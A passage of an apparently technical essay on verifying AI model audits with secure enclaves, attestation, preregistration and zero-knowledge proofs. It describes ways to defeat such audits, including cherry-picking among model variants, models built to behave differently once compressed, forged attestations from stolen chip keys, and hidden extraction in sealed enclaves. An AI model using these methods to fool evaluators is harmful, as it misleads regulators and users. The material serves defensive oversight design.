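- Some of Google's code stayed outside the allowlist scheme. Rewriting the model to run only on open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI could not inspect everything. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted it.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. Google publishes the source and the expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process.
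- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The uninspected code matters most for B. Redaction is acceptable only because a tool has checked that the hidden parts cannot send anything out, and here some of those parts had not been checked. Google's model server exchanged data through a connection between programs on the same machine, so it did not need network access to answer the prompts. That makes a leak less likely, but AVERI still had to trust Google about what the unseen code did.

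### When the host owns the model

*Double Blind Evals* argues that an enclave is secure because a cloud company and a chipmaker would have to collude to break it. This is reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the data. In the Gemini test, though, the cloud company also owned the model, so the evaluator's secret questions went onto machines run by the company they were meant to be kept from.

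The paper assumes that two parties would have to conspire to see the questions, and one of them was the party with the strongest motive to look. That party needed only the chipmaker's help, or a way to defeat the chip without it. Trask and colleagues write that the party hosting an enclave gains one special privilege, the ability to turn it off. But a host that owns the building also has physical access to the chips for as long as it likes, and enclaves have a history of hardware attacks.

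Google's role in the attestation weakens the assumption further. In the paper's design, each party checks the chip's report itself, without relying on a central service. In the test, AVERI relied on Google's services, so Google could in principle have vouched for software that was not running, without Intel's help. Nvidia's attestation covers the GPU, so it would probably not have exposed a change to the software on the main processor. AVERI also could not rebuild the operating system to check that its measurement matched the published source. AVERI therefore largely had to trust Google, rather than rely on the argument that two companies would have to collude.

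Nothing suggests that Google cheated, and it had little reason to. It sells the same enclave service to other customers, and proof of fraud would probably have hurt it far more than seeing some safety prompts for a year-old model would have helped. The incentives would be different if A's ability to release its best model depended on the test. But Isaac and colleagues go too far in saying that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, because this depends on Google's own attestation services and operating system working as described.

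B could avoid some of this by checking Intel's and Nvidia's signatures directly, provided the operating system had a reproducible build. A and B could also rent the enclave from a company that has no stake in the result, as in the 2024 trial. A would then have to send its encrypted weights to a machine outside its control. A developer with its own cloud has a reason to refuse, because the enclave's remaining weaknesses would put its weights at risk instead of B's questions.

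The parties also need a neutral host. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* points out that two users may accept an enclave on Amazon's cloud because both trust Amazon. But it is hard to name a cloud company that the governments of the United States and China would both accept.

### Computing cost and human effort

Trask and colleagues say that the enclave adds less than 5% computing overhead. They took this figure from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the GPU, and did not measure it in the Gemini test. In its newer post, Nvidia reports that models on Blackwell GPUs run at 98% of their normal speed at best.

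Measurements by Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, suggest that how much an enclave slows a model depends heavily on the kind of test. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves and so also has a commercial interest, report the results. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. Ordinary use was 6.7% slower in the enclave. When the researchers added a tool that records the model's internal activity, the enclave made the run 33.4% slower. On a second model, the slowdowns were 11.1% and 38.3%.

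The extra slowdown arises on the link between the main processor and the GPU, where the enclave encrypts every message. To produce one token, a piece of text about the length of a short word, the GPU carries out hundreds of operations. Normally the software saves this sequence once and then replays it with a single instruction per token. The recording tool cannot observe a replay, so the processor has to send the instructions one at a time, and the enclave encrypts each of them. Turning off the replay without adding the tool made the enclave 33.1% slower on the second model, which accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better-designed tool could avoid part of it.

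So the 5% figure looks slightly low but reasonable for a test that uses only the model's answers to questions, and much too low for one that examines the model's internals. Even the larger slowdown seems bearable, since a three-hour test would take about four hours.

Trask and colleagues think the main bottleneck is now the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. The evidence for this is thin but consistent. The 2024 trial timed a single call. Its organisers also meant to measure how long each organisation took to obtain internal approval, but they give no figure. *Double Blind Evals* contains no timings, but it reports that making all of Google's code open to inspection would have been too much work, whereas GPT-2 has no secret code to review. This suggests that the difficulty grows with the value of the model.

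Agreeing on what to run is hard even without secret code. The post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a prototype in which an open-weight language model inside an enclave reads both sides' private data and answers an agreed question about it. Both parties first sign a plan, drafted by one side and edited by the other, that lists the inputs, every step and the outputs. They have to settle the exact wording of the model's instructions without knowing how it will respond to data they have not seen. Each side can inspect the model, but can also practise on its own copy until it finds a text that fools the model. One reader of the post objected to letting the parties supply their own data, since they could alter it beforehand, and suggested that the enclave should query the data centre directly.

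Testing larger models will take more work. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of many machines with encrypted connections between them. Nvidia already encrypts the links among up to eight Blackwell GPUs. But in a bigger cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal how the model works. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

PySyft runs nothing until both sides approve, so A can block any test by rejecting B's code. Beers and Toner noticed the same veto in OpenMined's earlier projects, and they suggest laws that would require model owners to allow important research.

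## Audit results that users can check against the model they are using

Suppose A's model passes B's test and A puts it on sale. A customer who has read the result still cannot tell whether the model answering over the API is the one B tested. A could have switched to a cheaper version, or loaded the wrong file by mistake. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found no guarantee that the version of a model on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard matches the one on the developer's public API.

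It is hard to detect from outside when a provider substitutes another model for the one it advertises. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a provider that sends only a small share of requests to a substitute, which saves money and leaves most replies unchanged. To catch this, an auditor needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison and must allow for legitimate differences in how a provider runs it. Customers of a closed model have no such copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that no software-only method works reliably against a determined provider. It rates enclaves as the most robust option, provided users can check the models' hashes.

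*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme of this kind with six security goals. The recipient is anyone who later uses the model, and each reply comes with evidence that the audited model produced it.

| Goal | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Model verifiability | The attestation contains hashes of the model's weights and code |
| Audit verifiability | The result belongs to one approved version of the audit |
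| Confidentiality | The weights and the test data stay secret |
| Transparency | Anyone can see the hashes and rebuild the enclave's software |
| Statelessness | Nothing from one user's session survives into the next |
| Output verifiability | A user can check that a reply came from the audited model |

Schnabl and colleagues consider two adversaries. A network adversary can intercept, alter or forge messages. A physical and privileged adversary controls the machine and can copy its memory, return it to an earlier state or look for leaks through side channels such as timing. They leave out attacks that only block messages, an omission that matters for unfavourable results.

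### The three protocols

In the notation below, M is the full model, M_q a compressed copy, T the test (its code and its questions), R the result, p a user's prompt and x the reply. Att(M → M_q) is a hardware attestation that also includes the hashes of M and M_q, and so records that a known program turned M into M_q.

The first protocol, which is optional, compresses the model by quantisation so that it fits in an enclave. Quantisation rounds each weight to fewer bits, and going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size.

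1. An enclave starts, creates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing its measurements and public key.
2. The developer checks the attestation, encrypts M with a one-off key, and sends it with a copy of that key that only the enclave can unlock.
3. The enclave decrypts M and compresses it to M_q.
4. It publishes Att(M → M_q) in a transparency log.
5. It encrypts M_q, returns it to the developer and shuts down.

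The second protocol is the audit.

1. A new enclave starts and publishes its attestation as before.
2. The developer sends M_q and the auditor sends T, each encrypted under a separate key.
3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment that stops a malicious model or test from tampering with the measurements.
4. The test code produces one overall result, R.
5. The enclave publishes R and Att(M_q, T → R), then shuts down.

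According to the paper's text, this last attestation covers the result, but in the printed pseudocode the chip signs only the hashes of the model and the test. A programmer who followed the pseudocode literally would leave the result, R, unsigned, and anyone relaying the message could change a 23 to a 17. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system with a similar purpose that includes a hash of the score in the signed data. Schnabl and colleagues also leave preventing replays to whoever builds a real version.

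The third protocol answers a user.

1. An enclave downloads the published attestations and includes them in its own.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model. The enclave hashes it, and shuts down if the hash does not match the attestations.
3. The user checks the enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt, p.
4. The enclave runs the model and obtains the reply, x.
5. It sends the user x and Att(M, p → x, R), both encrypted.

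The developer never sees the test questions or the user's prompts, and the auditor never sees the model's weights. The user sees R but only a hash of the test, and so has to trust that the auditor and the regulator agreed on a test that measures something worthwhile. The user also has to trust the maker of the enclave hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also ran the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the protocols on several vendors' hardware so that recipients can choose which vendor to trust.

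The user can keep the final attestation as a receipt. If the model gives a dangerous answer, the user can use the receipt to show a regulator that the answer came from a model with score R, but has to reveal the prompt and the reply to do so. Schnabl and colleagues also imagine the operator of a self-driving car proving in court, after an accident, that the car's model had passed its audit.

R describes the model under the conditions of the test. The prototype's tests used specific instructions to the model and specific randomness settings, and a provider could serve the same weights with different ones. The user would notice only if the enclave's measurements included the instructions and settings. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies a similar design to scoring grant applications, and its list of approved components includes the prompt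 and the marking scheme as well as the model.

### What the prototype cost, and why

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which offered no GPU. They used Meta's openly available Llama-3.1-8B, with each of its eight billion weights compressed to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (user messages that may provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they also ran the compressed model on ordinary processors without an enclave, and the 16-bit version on a GPU.

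| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
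| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens a second, a reply of 300 tokens takes nearly three minutes. The GPU would need a second and a half.

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with ordinary processors that had no enclave, and the enclave multiplied the cost by another 2.2. Most of that increase came from Nitro needing a larger machine, at twice the hourly price, and leaving half its cores to the host. The enclave slowed the model itself by only about 10%.

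The enclave explains little of the lower accuracy, because it does not change the model's arithmetic. The first three columns come from the same compressed model, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences between them to random sampling. They attribute the gap between these results and the GPU's 58.9% to compression and a different limit on how much text the model could take in. Badly formatted answers may explain much of that gap, because the enclave's accuracy rises to 57.4% when replies that the scoring program could not read are excluded. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, the 4-bit model got 56.2% of its readable answers right and an 8-bit version got 57.5%.

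The toxicity figures come closest to a safety test, but the counts are too small to support strong conclusions. In the enclave, 12 of 500 replies were toxic, compared with 13 on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues also counted 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies from the 2-bit, 4-bit and 8-bit versions, and suggested that heavy compression might have minimal effect on toxicity. With counts this low, even a doubling would be only borderline statistically significant.

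Enclaves that include a GPU have since removed most of the overhead. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to reduce it to about five times. Chantasantitam and colleagues ran the uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B on all of MMLU in an enclave with an Nvidia H100. The run took 7.9 minutes, compared with 7.7 in the same enclave without the hashing and signing. It took 8.8 minutes when the test data stayed on disk, because the enclave then had to hash each question as it read it.

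Signing individual replies adds time because the enclave has to hash the model first. A single signed reply took 43 seconds instead of 15. Over a session of 50 prompts, the increase was modest, from 227 seconds to 256. A provider could presumably hash the model once and serve many users, but it would have to relax the rule that every session gets a new enclave.

Larger models now fit in enclaves too. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 1–3% on up to eight GPUs with well-configured software, and 30–40% with standard settings. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13–27% on a newer chip, much of which they could recover by changing the software. Both pairs work for companies in the confidential computing business. Yin and Wang also point out that when an enclave spans several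 GPUs, the host runs the software that controls the network between them. The attestation does not cover that software, so users have to take it on trust.

### An audit of the compressed copy

The first protocol lets a developer have M_q audited and then serve M. Schnabl and colleagues describe the audit of M_q as a valid approximation. But Att(M → M_q) proves only that M_q was made from M, and the two models may behave differently.

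*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models in up to eight compressed formats each. In nine cases, text quality held steady or improved while the model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Most of these cases involved two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Q4_K_M, the format that Schnabl and colleagues name in their comparison, changed the refusal rate by less than three points in all six models, although one of the six still failed Kadadekar's overall safety check.

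Kadadekar raises the usual concern that a developer tests the full model and then ships a compressed copy that refuses less. *Attestable Audits* tests the compressed copy instead, so the danger is that the copy refuses more than the full model. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found such a case. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, but its 4-bit copy complied with only 34.8%. An audit of the copy would have made the full model look safer than it is. Qwen2.5-3B shifted in the opposite direction on a different test. Q4_K_M, the format the prototype uses, shifted neither model's behaviour, so it may be fairly safe, but both studies used small models and neither supports a general rule.

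Tests of dangerous knowledge have a more predictable bias, because compression tends to make a model somewhat less capable and A wants a low score. If the limit is 20, a compressed copy might pass with 17 when the full model would fail with 21. A dishonest developer might also deliberately build a model that passes only when compressed. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave well at full precision and badly once compressed, and there is no obvious reason why someone couldn't do the reverse.

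Kaya concludes that each compressed build must be compared with its original. This leaves little reason to audit the compressed copy, since anyone who can test the original in an enclave does not need the copy. The simplest solution is to audit and serve the same file. GPU enclaves make this practical for the full model, and a developer who cannot use them could serve the compressed build, M_q, to customers.

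### Extraction through prompts

Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users may still learn something about the weights by sending many carefully chosen prompts. Any model that answers the public has this weakness, and researchers had already recovered part of a commercial model this way. The test questions are safer because they were only ever in the audit enclave.

The scheme may make extraction harder to notice, though, because developers usually look for suspicious patterns in customers' requests, and here they cannot read the prompts. Each session also starts in a new enclave with no memory of earlier ones, so software inside it cannot connect requests spread over several sessions. Users who want help with something dangerous may be harder to notice for the same reasons. A filter inside the enclave could catch some individual requests, but it would have to be part of the measured software,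 where attackers could study it.

### Unfavourable runs

The log has no record of runs whose results never reached it. The enclave sends its result through the host, which can read the score and withhold an unfavourable one unless the enclave encrypts the result for the log. Schnabl and colleagues exclude this kind of blocking from their threat model.

The auditor would know, because it has to supply the questions for each run. But the user would not, and an auditor paid by the developer may have little reason to tell them.

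In the prototype, the same compressed model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% on the same test, so a developer who wanted a low score could have published only the first. A full run of MMLU takes about eight minutes on one GPU, so 27 runs would take less than four hours.

Trying 27 different models gives a developer even more scope. If each of them is really over the limit but has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

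1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 related variants count for about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. If the same held here, the chance would be very roughly between 23% and 62%. Outsiders cannot correct for this because they don't know how many variants there are or how similar they are.

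The harm is smaller than on Chatbot Arena in one respect, because customers who check the hash get the variant that passed. Trying 27 variants and releasing the safest is also useful. But the published score will still overstate that variant's safety, because some of its lead over the others was luck.

A developer can also choose which tests to report. *GardenBench* (2026) describes how providers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and leave out the rest. In the audit scheme, the log could contain only genuine attestations and still omit failed tests.

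### Registering runs in advance

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently, with no option to withdraw it. For secret tests in enclaves, the equivalent would be to register each run before it starts. The enclave in *Attestable Audits* already publishes an attestation on starting, but this contains only its measurements and public key, so a start without a result would not reveal which model had failed. A stricter version could work as follows:

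1. The developer and the auditor log an entry with the hashes of the model and the test, the pass mark and the number of runs, and receive a receipt.
2. The enclave refuses to run without the receipt, and includes the entry's number in the signed result.
3. By a fixed date, every entry must have either a result or a signed explanation of why there is none.

A user could then see which runs had no result and whether the pass mark changed between runs. The number missing from Yang and Chen's calculation would also be available, but the similarity of the variants would still be unknown.

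The enclave makes this stronger than an ordinary promise to register, because an unregistered run produces no valid attestation. However, an enclave keeps no memory after it shuts down, so a host could present the same receipt twice. The auditor can close this loophole by sending the questions only once for each receipt, since a restarted enclave has new keys and cannot open the old message.

Registration does not stop a developer from rehearsing on questions it already has. All three of the prototype's benchmarks are public, so anyone can practise on them as often as they like. Registration works best with secret questions, which the developer sees only as a hash. Registration also reveals how many models a developer is testing and when. Padded commitments could hide which model each entry concerns until the result appears.

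*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that preregistration is more necessary when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cost no longer discourages people from rerunning it until they like the result. This seems right for audits, where the developer has a strong interest in the outcome.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol for registering AI evaluations. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes putting commitments to benchmark scores on a blockchain, so that no single operator controls the record. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting on evaluations, includes a field for whether there was a verifiable plan before the developers built the test. Few benchmarks seem to have one. According to a funding pitch on Manifund from a developer building a registration tool, the template's creators looked at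 635 benchmarks and found that field filled in for 0.0% of them. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require registration, whereas leading medical journals refuse to publish clinical trials that were not registered beforehand. Customers and regulators could enforce the same rule by rejecting any audit result that has no earlier entry in the log.

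## When the keys behind the certificates can no longer be trusted

Registering runs in advance works only if nobody can produce a valid hardware attestation without running the enclave. B has to assume that only a genuine chip holds the signing key. If the key has leaked, a forged attestation passes B's check and looks the same as a genuine one.

If A obtains the attestation key of one of its own chips, it can run any program on an ordinary computer, sign a report that lists the hashes B expects, and choose the score. A can also read B's questions, because B encrypts them with the public key in the report, and A can now put its own key there. A public log will probably accept the forged report because its signature is valid.

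Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that in 2025, academic teams with physical access to current Intel and AMD servers obtained secret signing keys, including the keys behind Intel's hardware attestations. This also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation.

The chipmakers replied that physical attacks lie outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is designed to resist. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Intel points out that it described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021, and it advises anyone relying on a machine to understand how well it is physically protected. AMD has no plans to provide mitigations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

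In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is the threat enclaves are supposed to address. The two sides seem to have different customers in mind. Chuang and colleagues observe that chipmakers design server enclaves for data centres whose operator keeps intruders out, while many customers use them because they don't want to trust the operator. B is one of these customers whenever A is the operator.

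### Who owns the machine

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) treats the data centre as a disinterested third party. It assumes that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue by attacking its own machines than it could gain. This is reasonable for a neutral cloud company, which has no stake in whether A's model scores 17 or 23. The attack would also involve several employees, any of whom might disclose it.

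The argument fails if A owns the machine, as Google did in the Gemini test, because A has a motive to forge a passing score and employs everyone who would know. If B owns the machine, A's weights are at risk, and B could forge a failing score.

A cloud company may also be unable to stay neutral. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual warns that a government could secretly compel a cloud company to help it. The engineer also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell, and a government could demand those keys. These risks matter most between rival states, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American.

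The Weight Custody Manifest, a specification that OPAQUE released in September 2026, has to cope with an untrusted owner. It is meant to let a developer's weights run on a customer's own hardware without the customer being able to copy them. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange:

1. The customer's program asks a key broker for a nonce.
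2. The processor, and the GPU if required, sign reports that include the nonce, a measurement of the program and a fresh encryption key.
3. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures, their freshness and whether anyone has revoked the keys.
4. If everything matches the developer's conditions, the broker sends the key that decrypts the weights, sealed so that only that program can open it.

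A valid signature looks the same whether the key behind it is authorised or was extracted by an attacker, which is an acknowledged limit of the scheme. OPAQUE refers readers to research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. The developer can withdraw access later, but this would not recover weights the customer had already copied.

The public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, so it doesn't test any hardware. The 91 tests in the public suite cover the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

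### Revoking a stolen key

Chipmakers publish lists of keys that recipients should no longer accept. *TEE.fail* presents a bot that issued fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key, and Intel responded by updating its list in November 2025. Anyone who refreshed their copy after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November should now reject the bot's attestations. The sample checking tool supplied with the bot still accepts them because it contains an older copy of the list.

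B could make the same mistake by checking reports offline, a convenience that TRACE offers. B should set a maximum age for the revocation list, as it does for the evidence.

Revocation also depends on someone discovering the leak. The researchers announced theirs, but A would keep quiet. If A used a stolen key only for the one test that mattered, the forgery might never be discovered. Once a key is on the revocation list, B cannot tell from the signatures alone which earlier reports signed with that key were genuine.

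Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* describes a recovery process for flaws that an update can fix, in which machine owners install new components and recipients use attestation to check the result. But Chuang and colleagues report Intel's view that no update to the processor's internal code can repair the 2025 weakness in its memory encryption. Revocation therefore deals with one key at a time and leaves the weakness in every similar machine.

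### Guarded premises and proof of location

Owners of existing chips can still restrict physical access to them. The large cloud companies protect their data centres with armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines, considers machines in these data centres more resistant to physical attack. Physical security does not stop every attack, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that software alone was enough to obtain root key material from an older generation of AMD servers.

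B also needs to know that the machine is behind those guards. Rezabek and colleagues point out that current attestations certify what code is running but not where. The Ritual engineer gives the example of Google's standard confidential machines. Anyone can run the firmware that Google publishes on a suitable computer in a basement, and the resulting report looks like one from Google's data centre.

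There are several ways to supply the missing evidence:

- **The operator's signature.** With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement, a hosting company signs a statement that it controls a particular chip. When the Ritual engineer wrote, Intel had not released the tools for this, and AMD had announced no equivalent.
- **A second chip.** Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with one from a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified. The recipient checks that the two describe the same machine, so that nobody can pair a report from a guarded machine with one from elsewhere. The prototype runs on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's enclaves lack some of the measurements it needs.
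- **Human witnesses.** In the Proof of Cloud alliance, a separate project, people verify that specific hardware is under a given provider's control. They have to do this for each processor, which is hard to scale.
- **A list of approved chips.** B accepts reports only from chips known to be in secure places. Chuang and colleagues describe this as more restrictive than checking the location alone.

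The first two methods rely on the cloud company being honest. If A is the cloud company, its signature on a statement about its own building gives B almost no assurance. Witnesses whom A and B chose together would help more, but they would have to make sure that nobody opened or replaced the machine after they left.

The time that signals take to travel provides evidence that does not rely on the owner's word. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives after a round trip of t seconds came from a distance of at most

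d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from several known points give overlapping circles, and *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) uses the overlap to disprove false claims about a machine's location. In its test, one of 169 measuring points reported a physically impossible time because its own registered location was wrong, and the method discarded it.

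Such a check might show that a machine is on the wrong continent, but it could not distinguish a guarded data centre from A's workshop across the street. It also locates only the device that replies, which need not be the one doing the work if A has copied the machine's key.

Newer hardware has so far helped only partly. Intel says that an extra protection mode on its recent server chips helps against one of the 2025 attacks, but *TEE.fail* also affected those generations of chips. *TEE Anchor* considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware fixes as of 2026. The Ritual engineer describes research into openly designed chips in which probing would tend to destroy the keys, but expects them to take years. Some proposals for monitoring data centres avoid mutually trusted chips.

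### Three vendors instead of one

B could ask A to run the same test in three enclaves from different vendors and accept the score only if all three report it. Suppose that each enclave has a 10% chance of being broken, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the failures are independent. A forger has to break all three, and the chance of that is

0.1³ = 0.001, or 0.1%

But every enclave holds a copy of the weights and the questions, so breaking any one of them exposes the secrets. The chance that at least one breaks is

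1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 27.1%

| | One enclave | Three enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a forger can fake the result | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that the secrets leak | 10% | 27.1% |

Redundancy makes the result a hundred times less likely to be forged, but the secrets nearly three times as likely to leak. Requiring all three enclaves to agree also lets anyone who controls one of them block a true result. If B accepted any two matching reports, controlling one enclave would no longer be enough to block the result, but the chance of a forgery would rise to 2.8%.

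Real failures are unlikely to be independent. The 2025 findings affected both Intel and AMD, and Nvidia's GPU attestation relies on the enclave in the main processor. If A owns all three machines, the skills and access it uses to break one may well let it break the others. If the machines always failed together, both chances would stay at 10% and the extra machines would provide no benefit.

The best number of vendors therefore depends on what is secret. The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues used an openly available model and public questions, so it had no secrets to leak and could have used any number of vendors. For A's most valuable weights, one enclave in a well-guarded neutral building may be the better choice. A and B could also split each secret among the machines so that none holds all of it, a technique called multi-party computation. This removes the conflict in principle,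 but the Ritual engineer warns that it adds significant delay and network traffic, which would probably be severe for a large model.

### When the algorithm weakens

A stolen key compromises whatever depends on that key, but if someone finds a practical way to calculate an algorithm's private keys from its public ones, every signature made with that algorithm becomes doubtful. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate private keys this way for the most widely used public-key methods. Nobody has built one, but governments are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers.

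On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to speed up this move. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). After consulting the companies, the agencies concluded that the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

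The agencies did not name the affected systems. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal" but could not yet give all the details (Arab News, *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the discoveries affect the signatures on hardware attestations.

Two days earlier Anthropic had published its own results on lattices, the mathematical structures used in two of the main post-quantum standards. British officials said the undisclosed discoveries were separate from this work, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026). Anthropic's new quantum method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe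 Security* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice both standards use. So even a chip with post-quantum signatures may need different ones later.

The NSA warned that the algorithms in hardware roots of trust may be hard to update during a device's life, and that buyers who neglect this may face costly replacements (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). A and B's choice of hardware therefore matters when they buy it, because a long agreement that relies on today's chips could outlast the security of their signatures.

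### Recorded messages and old signatures

Broken encryption exposes old messages as well as new ones. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later". If A hosts the enclave, A can copy all of B's encrypted questions as they pass through its network. The enclave destroys its private key when it shuts down, but its public key remains in the report. Someone who can calculate the private key from the public key in 2035 can then read the copied questions. Weights from 2026 may be worth little by then, but questions about biological weapons could still be dangerous.

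No later upgrade can protect a message that A has already recorded, so B needs post-quantum encryption before it sends anything. This is usually easier than getting new signatures, because software in the enclave can set up the encrypted channel, whereas the root signing key is fixed in the chip. US government deadlines follow a similar order. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that the most important civilian federal systems must adopt post-quantum methods for exchanging keys by the end of 2030 and for signatures by the end of 2031. On 3 December the standards agency, NIST, said it would publish a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

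Old signatures are easier to protect, because a transparency log can show that they existed before the key was compromised. Suppose that C signs A's certificate in March 2026 and logs it the same day. In 2035 someone works out C's private key and signs a false certificate dated March 2026. The signature is valid, but the log has no entry for the false certificate from that month. A recipient who requires such an entry will reject the forgery and can still accept the original.

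The log also needs protection, because its operator signs it with an algorithm that may fail too. Before the algorithm fails, either the operator has to sign the log's latest hash again with a stronger one, or independent parties have to keep dated copies of the hash. The hashes should stay secure longer than the signatures, because known quantum attacks weaken them much less than they weaken today's public-key signatures.

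A padded commitment is safer for A to put in the log than an encrypted test result, which someone may record now and be able to read later. Even with a quantum computer, finding 256 bits of random padding would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

Logging gives less protection against key theft. A log entry from March 2026 proves that the certificate existed by then, but not that C's key was still secret when someone signed with it. If C later learns that the theft happened in May, recipients can keep the certificates logged before May and discard the rest. If nobody knows the date, they have to look for other evidence that each certificate is genuine.

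## Zero-knowledge proofs of a test result

A runs the test on its own computers, which B does not have to trust, and sends B a zero-knowledge proof of the result that B can check by arithmetic. B relies on mathematical assumptions instead of a chipmaker. The proof contains no signature from a chip, so a stolen hardware key does not help anyone forge it. However, proving what a large language model did takes tens of times as much computing as running the model, whereas an enclave often adds only a few per cent.

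### The statement and its three properties

Suppose B's test T has n questions with known answers. The score of a model M is

score(M, T) = 100 × (number of questions in T that M answers correctly) / n

A wants to prove that it knows a model M and a random number r such that

c = Commit(M; r) and score(M, T) < 20

Both parties know the commitment c, the test T and the limit of 20. Only A knows M and r.

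*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the properties that such a proof needs. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both parties follow the rules, B always accepts. Soundness means that if the statement is false, A cannot get B to accept it, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that B learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers usually establish this last property by showing that B could have written a realistic record of the whole exchange alone, without access to M, so the record cannot contain anything about M.

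For model certification, the proof must also show that A possesses M and r, a property called knowledge soundness. A proof that some low-scoring model matching c exists would be worthless, because a hash function has far more possible inputs than outputs, so almost any value of c is a commitment to some low-scoring model that nobody has built.

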